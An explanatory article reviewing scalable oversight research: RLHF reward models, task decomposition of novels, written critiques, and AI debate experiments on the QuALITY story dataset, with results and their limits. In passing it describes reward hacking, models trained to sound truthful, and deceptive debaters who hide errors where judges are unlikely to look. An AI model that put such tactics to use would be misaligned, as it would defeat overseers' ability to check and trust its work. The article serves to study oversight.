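# Do AI oversight methods tested on fiction work on code, science, contracts and deceptive documents?

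## What it means to test oversight on stories, and what transfer would be

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback on an AI system's work when the overseer, human or machine, cannot fully check it unaided. It is needed because developers train language models partly on human judgments of the models' output, and those judgments are of little use if the people making them cannot tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

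Many of the best-known experiments in AI oversight used fiction. Models summarised novels, or argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Whether the findings carry over to code, science, contracts or text written to deceive depends a good deal on how the stories differ from that material.

Suppose a company asks an employee to approve two pieces of work by an AI. One is a program of several thousand lines that calculates customers' bills, and the other is a one-page summary of a novel. She can't program and hasn't read the novel. She can run the program on a few bills and see that the results are plausible, and she can see that the summary is well written and coherent. But the program may mishandle refunds and the summary may name the wrong murderer, and she couldn't tell from these checks. She could find out if she spent a week reading the novel and a few years learning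 to program, but then using the AI wouldn't have saved any work.

The employee here is the judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

### The protocols

A few false positives in an office are a nuisance, but they do more damage when developers use these mistaken approvals to train the next model. This is roughly what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the process. People compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to raise the predicted score. Developers use the reward model because people would be far too slow to rate everything.

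For text, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a person would prefer one response to another. In the usual form, if responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then

log [ P(person prefers a) / P(person prefers b) ] = r(a) − r(b)

so a lead of two points means that people should prefer a about 88% of the time. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful. This is one route to reward hacking, which means raising the score that a judge or reward model gives without doing the task better.

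Task decomposition splits a task into parts that a person can judge, then combines the results. Wu and colleagues give the example of a report on climate policy. One part is a list of the most promising interventions, which breaks down into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. The splitting can continue until a person can answer or check every remaining question. Their own project applied the method to whole novels, summarising passages and then summarising the summaries.

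A critique is a written comment that identifies a flaw in an answer. The judge still evaluates the whole task, but the critique shows her where to look. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about a story with a quiet king. The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that the setting is a video game. A judge who reads the critique can find the word "Minecraft" at the end of the passage and decide. The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as with a bug in code. It helps only if the judge does confirm the flaw. *When does debate help a weak judge?* distinguishes critiques that the judge uses as a chance to verify from critiques she treats as testimony. If she takes the critique on trust, she is relying on one unchecked AI output instead of another.

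Critiques can be wrong too, and then somebody has to point out the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this chain of critiques into a full debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge and each is rewarded only for winning. In the original proposal the systems choose their own answers and may even agree, while later experiments mostly assign them opposite answers. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

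In their clearest example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but she can add, and she can test whether a single number is prime. So Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If Alice's total is wrong, either the two counts do not add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong, and Bob points to the error. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about one number. The judge can therefore settle the original claim by checking some sums and testing that number. If Alice's original total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

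Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q:

- H(q): the judge answers alone. This corresponds to P, the problems that a computer can solve quickly.
- ∃x H(q, x): an AI supplies an answer x and the judge checks it. This is NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.
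- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): the answer x must survive every objection y that a second AI can raise.

Each extra round adds another layer, and a debate whose length can grow with the question can solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in length-limited Go. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows a fixed procedure, and nobody has either.

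To learn whether the second debater adds anything, experimenters need a comparison with just one AI. In assigned consultancy, one AI argues for an answer the experimenters give it, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, with a single unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it believes. A capable AI is right well over half the time, so a judge who simply agrees with it will score well but repeat all its mistakes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. The significance of a finding that debate "beats consultancy" therefore depends on which kind of consultancy was tested.

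### QuALITY and the hidden text

These protocols are meant for cases where nobody knows the right answer, but an experimenter must know it to score the judge. The usual workaround is sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues developed from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It requires a task at which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without expert help, and the experts (or an answer key) mark the outcome at the end. Suitable tasks are hard to find. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how long stories became a common stand-in, with someone who has read the story as the expert and someone who hasn't as the non-expert.

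Most of these tests draw on one dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Of the texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and they are mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Twenty-two hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read the texts in full and wrote questions with four options each. One question asks what a character called Russell fears most: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. (Being lost and alone.)

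Two groups of readers then answered the questions. The first group had no time limit. Their votes, together with the writer's own answer, determined the answer key, and Pang and colleagues discarded any question that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. The second group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. Questions that most of these timed readers got wrong went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 questions, about half the total. When new readers later answered a sample of the HARD questions with no time limit, their majority vote matched the key 89.1% of the time, so the key is good but not perfect. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also cut the four options to two, the correct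 one and the most tempting wrong one, so that a judge who guesses scores 50%.

Stories appealed to researchers because anyone who reads English well can judge answers about them, so nobody had to recruit chemists or programmers. The answers can be checked against the text. And because the events are invented, a judge who can't see the text knows almost nothing about them, so hiding the story is an easy way to turn an able reader into a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues used a milder version, giving participants the story but only five minutes with it.

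Stories also suited the AI debaters. Khan and colleagues observed that a model assigned to defend a wrong answer in mathematics or general knowledge often concedes, which ruins the debate. A long story contains many quotations that make a wrong answer look right.

Hiding the text creates an information gap, in which the judge lacks a text that the AI has read but is otherwise about as capable. The longer-term worry is a capability gap, in which the judge sees the same material as the AI but reasons about it less well. Irving and colleagues deliberately used an information gap to stand in for a capability gap, because in 2018 few systems could reason better than a person. In their first experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit, and a third, acting as judge, saw only the few pixels that the other two chose to reveal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes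 earlier debate experiments as mainly using a difference in information to simulate a difference in capability.

The substitution matters because an information gap shrinks every time a debater reveals a passage, since the judge can read it as well as anyone, while a capability gap may not shrink at all. The employee cannot tell that the line in the billing program is faulty even when she is looking at it. Kenton and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on hidden texts, and argue that tests should include gaps in skills such as mathematical and logical reasoning.

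### Three senses of transfer

The claim that an oversight method "works beyond stories" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Transfer can mean that, in the new domain, a judge still does better with the protocol than the same judge does alone. For example, debate helps on code if a judge who reads a debate catches more wrong programs than she does alone, without rejecting more correct ones.

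Transfer can also mean that the ranking of protocols stays the same, so that debate beats consultancy on logic puzzles as it did on stories. That can happen even where debate doesn't help the judge. Suppose the judge gets 70% of the puzzles right alone, 68% with debate and 55% with consultancy. Debate still beats consultancy, but the judge does best without either. This is a realistic possibility because a judge who can't see the story can do little better than guess, so almost any honest information will help her, while a judge facing a logic puzzle has the whole problem in front of her from the start.

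In the remaining sense of transfer, a judge or reward model learns from examples in one domain and then scores work in another. Developers want this to work because they could then train the judge where answers are easy to check and use it where they are not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call the first kind of task a training proxy and the second the true task. They also point out that nobody can directly measure how well skill carries over to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. An experimenter can use a target domain with a hidden answer key, but only where somebody already knows the answers.

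### Properties that differ between domains

Six properties of a domain seem to affect the judge's job most directly, and differences in them could make a protocol that helps with stories fail with contracts.

For a debate to be useful, the judge must be able to see the evidence. Irving and colleagues remark that two people cannot usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays covered. The evidence the debaters reveal must also be genuine. Khan and colleagues had software compare each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and mark the ones that matched. A debater could still quote selectively or offer an unmarked quotation, but could not pass off an invented one as verified.

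Genuine excerpts help most when a short quotation can settle the question. Many questions about stories need more than that. Readers with no time limit rated 81.3% of QuALITY's HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, and about a quarter as needing a third of the text or more. Excerpts help even less when a lawyer asks whether a contract lacks a clause, because no quotation can show that something is absent.

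Tasks also differ in whether they split into independent parts. Counting primes does, and the results for the parts can be added together. Irving and colleagues were themselves unsure that debate gives the right outcome when a judge must weigh several lines of evidence that combine less simply. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. The papers would be strong support if they were independent. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, they can fail together, and a judge who assessed every paper correctly would still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Novels have a similar problem, because a late chapter may make little sense without the earlier ones.

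Some domains offer a mechanical check, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge (anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus), but they are troublesome when human judgment is systematically flawed. Mechanical checks also have limits. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story but not what it means, and the billing program could pass every test its author wrote and still get refunds wrong.

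A judge who already knows the subject can catch errors more easily, but she can also ignore the debate and answer for herself, which makes it hard to tell what the debate contributed. Her beliefs may also be false. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. Judges have no firm opinions about Russell before the debate, but many people have them about science or politics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore treats the judges' starting positions as something to control across its experiments.

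Finally, whoever produced the work may want to mislead. Someone hiding a mistake puts it where the reviewer is unlikely to look, whereas an accidental mistake could be anywhere. Experiments usually create the intent by assigning a debater the wrong answer or, as Saunders and colleagues did, by having people write summaries with deliberate flaws. Training can produce much the same pattern without any intent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise a model for reviewers' approval, its remaining errors concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who finds three errors in such work has learned little about how many are left.

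## Summarising whole novels with human feedback

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise entire novels from human feedback, splitting the task so that nobody had to read a book to train it. Having people read each book and then rate summaries of it would have been far too slow. The labelers they hired took more than twelve hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to summarise it. The team estimated that the working time behind about 100,000 smaller judgments and demonstrations would have covered 2,000 books at most.

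The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it couldn't read a whole novel at once either.

### From passages to a whole book

A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 passages for an average book. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, leaving about 20 second-level summaries. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the book. The model also received, as context, as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

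The model was trained on individual points, or nodes, of this tree. Labelers first wrote summaries for it to imitate. Later they read the input at a node and chose the better of two model-written summaries. The model then trained on these choices by RLHF, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation. No reward passed between nodes, so a low-level summary was rewarded for matching labelers' preferences at its own node, whether or not it helped with summaries higher up.

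A labeler who had never opened the book could do this because each judgment concerned only a page or two of text. At the bottom of the tree, she spent about two and a half minutes reading the passage and a minute and a half on each comparison. Higher up, she read a string of summaries and judged whether the new summary was accurate, covered what mattered and made sense. Her instructions told her to judge it against those summaries, not the book. She therefore had the same text as the model at every node, which closed the information gap. But if a labeler missed a false statement at one level, labelers at the next level would treat it as true. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text, which might have limited the build-up of errors. They put this off because their models could process so little text at once and because it would have complicated the labelers'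 task.

### The test on forty books

For the final test, they used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. GPT-3's training data ended before then, which mattered because the model had already learned about famous books in training. When the team renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, the summariser still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort.

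Two labelers read each new book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but their average was far below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and the model often credited one character with another's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency.

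In the largest model, reinforcement learning on human comparisons did clearly better than imitation alone, so the labelers' piecemeal judgments improved the summaries of whole books. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these judgments worked better than judgments of whole books, because they considered that comparison infeasible.

One of their models trained only on the first subtree, which is the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book and the one summary that joins them. It summarised full books about as well as a model trained on the whole tree. This is encouraging for oversight because people had supervised only the easiest steps, and the skill carried over to later passages and higher levels of the tree. But every step in this tree is the same kind of task. In a report on climate policy, estimating the effect of food waste and weighing it against other measures are different tasks, and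 success at the first may be weak evidence of success at the second.

The whole-tree model was also a weak comparison. Its last version was noticeably worse than the one before, and the team could not explain why or rule out a bug. They noticed that labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so human feedback probably became noisier towards the top of the tree.

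### Was fiction the easy case?

Wu and colleagues chose narrative fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of book to summarise. Their results also suggest this. Six of the 40 test books were non-fiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Six books is a small sample, and the team did not call this strong evidence.

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) later applied the same cutting and merging to far more documents, 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent novels. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models without further human feedback. The summaries of novels were generally worse. On a measure that compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, the larger model scored 48.2 on the court documents and 42.2 on the novels. Some of that difference may come from the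 measure, since two good summaries of a novel can select different events.

Fiction was easy for the labeler to understand, though, whereas even one page of a chemistry paper may be too hard for her. Splitting a text reduces how much she must read but does much less to reduce the knowledge she needs. The project therefore tested decomposition on a task that was hard for the model but easy for the labeler to judge one page at a time.

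### What the pieces leave out

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model, which had only that passage, reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A labeler who saw only the same passage could easily have approved the summary.

Other losses occur even when every step is done well. A mystery may depend on a detail in chapter two that looks trivial until the last chapter, and a good summary of chapter two leaves it out. Small signs of resentment may add up to a main theme over a whole book, though each is too slight for a chapter summary. More careful labelers would not prevent these losses, because each summary is a fair account of its own passage.

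Errors also compound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an important detail has a 0.9 chance of surviving each round of summarising, independently of the other rounds. Its chance of surviving all four levels is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so a third of such details vanish from a process in which each step looks 90% reliable. To keep 90% of them to the end, each step would have to keep about 97.4%. Wu and colleagues' ratings fit this picture, with full-book summaries scoring well below the summaries at any single step.

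The tree does help people find mistakes afterwards, since they can trace a doubtful statement down to the passage it came from. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) automates this search. It takes one claim from the final summary, looks for supporting sentences in the summaries directly below, and works down to the book. If the claim is supported at one level but not further down, the error probably entered at the last level that supported it. Some claims need several sources at once. For example, "The company bought two startups in 2020" may rest on two lower summaries that each mention one purchase, so checking the claim against each one separately would wrongly reject it.

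Ou and Lapata tried to prevent errors by giving the model sentences from the original text at each merge. They checked the results by hand for one novel. With merging alone, 59.1% of the claims in the summary were correct, and adding key sentences from the book raised this to 72.7%. When the sentences replaced the lower summaries, only 48.8% were correct. This is evidence from a single novel, but it suggests that the model needs both the lower summaries and the source text when merging.

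### Scientific papers and longer documents

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation Ought, applied task decomposition to scientific papers. The researchers began with a system that picked the paragraph of a paper most relevant to a question and answered the question from it. A developer ran the system on papers with known answers, looked for the intermediate step that had failed, split or rewrote that step, and tried again. The table gives accuracy on held-out test papers.

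| Task | Items tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well patients kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-technology papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The method for the third task came from the second, with new worked examples, so the design itself carried over from medicine to computing.

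Most of the improvement came from finding the right paragraphs. On the patients' task, the original system wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, each time because it had picked a paragraph without the answer. The team also worked on the simpler question of whether a trial had used a placebo at all, where results rose from 71% to 98%. Nearly all of that rise came from putting the question to every paragraph and pooling the answers. The team also broke the question into steps that followed their own reasoning, which were to list the groups in the trial, describe each, and ask whether any received a placebo, but this contributed almost nothing. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the same question, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

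The study's larger limitation as a test of oversight is that the supervisor was the developer, who always had the correct answer and used the visible steps for debugging. Nobody tested whether a person without the answers could have judged the steps correctly. Even correct steps may not lead to a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite an estimate by Press and others that when language models answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time.

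More recent systems let the model decide how to split the text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long document outside the model, which writes code to search it, cut it up and call further models on the pieces. Unlike the 2021 summariser, the model can return to the source text at any point. On questions whose answers depend on nearly every line of a 131,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 44 alone and 56 with this method. On questions about large bodies of code, the score rose from 24 to 62, partly because some of the code was too long for GPT-5 to read at once.

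Splitting a text can also make results worse. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared the same method with plain models over a range of lengths and found that the method often did worse than the plain models on texts under 131,000 tokens. *SEER* (2026) suggests that when an answer depends on a chain of facts in different passages, giving the passages to separate calls can break the chain. This could also explain the misread request for a dance. Splitting does much less harm when the task is counting or labelling lines.

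The novels in Ou and Lapata's collection average about 133,000 tokens, and GPT-5 can take in 272,000, so a developer who only wants a good summary has less reason to split up a novel than in 2021. The other reason for splitting, that a person can't judge the whole, is as strong as before, but no human judges the steps in these newer systems. In 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still described having people check easier subtasks and passing their judgments upwards as something a protocol could do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) says scalable oversight has had limited empirical validation. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the work by expertise, using labels that rule out one answer without identifying the right one.

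### How often people miss a false statement

All of this assumes that people judge the small pieces reliably. Wu and colleagues reported labelers' preferences and ratings, which don't show how many false statements the labelers missed. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *STORYSUMM*. Three AI models each summarised 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most of them under a page long, for a total of 96 summaries.

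Three hired annotators marked every sentence that the story did not support. They agreed with one another almost perfectly, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Three of the researchers then judged the same summaries and argued out their differences. A further group of annotators worked from a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested, an early cousin of the written critiques discussed later. The researchers merged the errors from all three groups, after discarding false alarms from the last, and found that 60 of the 96 summaries contained at least one. Their percentages translate into these counts:

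| Judges | Summaries they passed | Passed despite an error | Sound summaries they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 61 | 25 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 53 | 17 | 0 |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 31 | 10 | 15 |

The zeros are an artefact of the merged answer key, which accepts every error that the first two groups reported. The false positives are worrying, because careful people who had the whole story and agreed with each other still passed 25 faulty summaries out of 61. The near-80% agreement among Wu and colleagues' readers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since two readers can overlook the same error.

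Many of the missed errors were small. In one story a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her a Karen, but the summary attributes both actions to the first man. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. But that group also accepted suggestions of errors that weren't there, and so rejected 15 sound summaries. Pass rates also depended on who the judges were. In an earlier trial, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while the researchers passed 45%.

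Some of these disputes have no clear answer. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) re-examined the same summaries and also labelled most of the unfaithful claims as subjective. The miss rates probably include some differences of interpretation, but who called whom a Karen is a question of fact.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so that they would not have to read them for the study. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books. The models had made most of the summaries by cutting a book into sections, summarising each one and merging the results. The share of faithful claims ranged from 69% for Mixtral, an open model, to 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. About half of the false claims that the team analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, so a reader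 could not simply point to a contradicting sentence.

Kim and colleagues also tried to replace the human readers with models from early 2024. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of false claims a checker catches with the share of the claims it flags that are false, and equals 1 for a perfect checker. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the entire book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and only 0.26 with the passages that human readers had quoted as evidence, even though those readers knew the book and quoted it honestly.

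People may also apply a looser standard than researchers assume. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often pass a three-sentence summary with one false sentence because two-thirds of it is right. They had five language models judge individual sentences in four general summarisation benchmarks, and compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. The verdicts followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than the strict rule for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. They also checked by hand a sample of summaries that people had passed but in which all five models objected to the same sentence or sentences. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unsupported. They warn that a model trained on verdicts like these may learn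 the same tolerance for long answers that are mostly correct.

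## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

When a labeler in the novel-summarising project overlooked a false statement, nobody pointed it out to her. Debate adds an opponent who benefits from pointing out false statements. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University, Anthropic and elsewhere used the QuALITY dataset to test whether such an opponent helps a judge who hasn't read the story. They found no benefit in early experiments and a large benefit in later ones, although the questions came from the same dataset.

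### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. About half of the answers they defended were wrong. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending wrong answers had a reason to mislead.

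The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could see the whole story but didn't have time to read it all. On some questions they had only the story, on others the story and the extracts, and on others the arguments as well. They were most accurate when they had the extracts but not the arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of those who replied said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals, since neither writer had seen what the other wrote.

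*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up, added rebuttals of the original arguments by further writers. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a trial group. They had five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant, but the results gave no sign that the arguments helped.

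One question in this experiment was about an alien ship that has trapped some people. The correct answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer said bounty hunters instead of masters. Both debaters quoted the same line, in which the ship worries about displeasing its masters. The debater defending the correct answer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good objection, but no quotation can prove it, whereas a judge with access to the story could check it herself.

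### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, worked as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotation that the judge knew to be word for word. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer. She could then stop, or ask questions and pay a small penalty for another round. Her score was

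log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times she continued. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would score −1. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes, and the penalty discourages her from continuing until the debaters have quoted the whole story. On average, debates between people revealed only 3.5% of it.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of assigned consultancies with a single human expert. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after the team adjusted for who was judging. But the team added consultancy partway through the project, so the debate and consultancy sessions were not perfectly matched. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Judges in consultancy would have scored better by putting 50% on each answer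 at the start, because extra rounds lowered their scores and they were sometimes confidently wrong.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. This was partly because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, which left little for an opponent to expose. GPT-4 consultants with wrong answers fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates was repeated.

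A few months later, Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with model debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round. A consultant had 300 words per round, so judges read about as much in both setups. At each turn the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy, which like the judges could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the experiments with a hidden story.

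| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for people without help came from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point improvement is approximate. The model judge reached 92.5% when it could read the story, which means that debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between no help and full access:

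(76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.63

The result also held in a small rerun. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* used the same code on 40 questions, without the step that selects persuasive arguments. A GPT-4 Turbo judge scored 82.5% with debate and 40% without help. With a consultant, the judge scored 97.5% when the consultant argued for the right answer and 32.5% when the consultant argued for the wrong one, an average of 65%.

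### Why the later experiments succeeded

Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences from the experiments that found no benefit. Their judges could ask questions, their debates could always go another round, and their judges could not skim the story. They made all three changes at once, so they can't tell from their own data which mattered.

Khan and colleagues found that human judges who only read a finished debate were as accurate as those who asked questions during it. A limit of three rounds was enough, and model judges did best after only one or two. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported a simpler test, in which each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Before any training on the task, a judge based on Claude 2 chose correctly 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a judge that saw only the question and answers.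 The test was close to the one-turn design that failed in 2022, except that the judge could not read the story. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason debate helped here and not in 2022, although the debaters and judges were different too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly suggests that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

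The comparison had also changed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help when they compared judges who had extracts and arguments with judges who had only extracts. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had no extracts. Khan's team later tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The model was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. As in the 2022 study, the judge benefited from the quoted evidence but not from the arguments added to it.

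Much of debate's benefit on QuALITY may therefore come from giving two opponents a reason to search the story for the best evidence. Human judges seem to have used debate this way, since 81% of survey respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. Debate would then be less useful in domains where the evidence is hard to quote.

### Quotations the judge can trust

If debaters could invent quotations, a judge who can't read the story would have almost no reliable evidence. When asked what Russell fears most, one debater says he dreads being lost and alone, the other says he dreads losing his mind, and each describes a scene to prove it. The judge can't tell which scene is in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater with the wrong answer could make up an entire alternative plot.

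A quotation checker limits a debater defending a false account to lines the author wrote. The debater can still quote a line in which Russell sounds half mad and leave out the next one, but the opponent can then quote it. A true account of the story should fit every line that either side finds, while a false one may fit the lines its defender chose and fail on the line the opponent quotes next.

Khan and colleagues based their quotation checker on an earlier one by Radhakrishnan and told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway, so the protection depends on the judge following the rule as well as on the software. The software is only this simple because a story is a single fixed text. Khan and colleagues expected debates in other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.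 They also left open whether debate would still work when the evidence is much larger than one story, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

An obvious worry about rewarding AI systems for winning debates is that they will become better at misleading the judge. To test this, Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's chance of winning is

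1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge chooses. Developers could therefore calculate them, and train models to raise them, on questions to which nobody knows the answer.

The team built 20 debaters from four language models, using different amounts of selection and revision to improve their arguments, and entered them in a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Opponents argued each question twice, swapping answers, so neither benefited from having the easier side. Each debater received an overall rating, and the team then used the answer key to rate it separately on its debates for right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

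When two copies of the same debater debate each other, that advantage determines how often the judge is right. By the formula above, an advantage of 200 points would give 76% accuracy. Khan and colleagues ran such debates on 400 new questions and found that the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. The trend also held with two other models as judges.

This result is encouraging, but it is not quite evidence that rhetorical skill helps the judge. The best predictor of a debater's rating was the underlying model, and stronger debaters used longer quotations and more genuine ones. They may have been persuasive largely because they were good at finding evidence. The evidence from human judges is also thinner. They were more accurate with debaters based on GPT-4 Turbo than with those based on Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, but about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though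 those debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. In the team's preliminary trials, human judges reached at least 86% accuracy with GPT-4 debaters without the selection step, so selecting for persuasiveness probably doesn't explain much of the improvement on Michael and colleagues' 78%.

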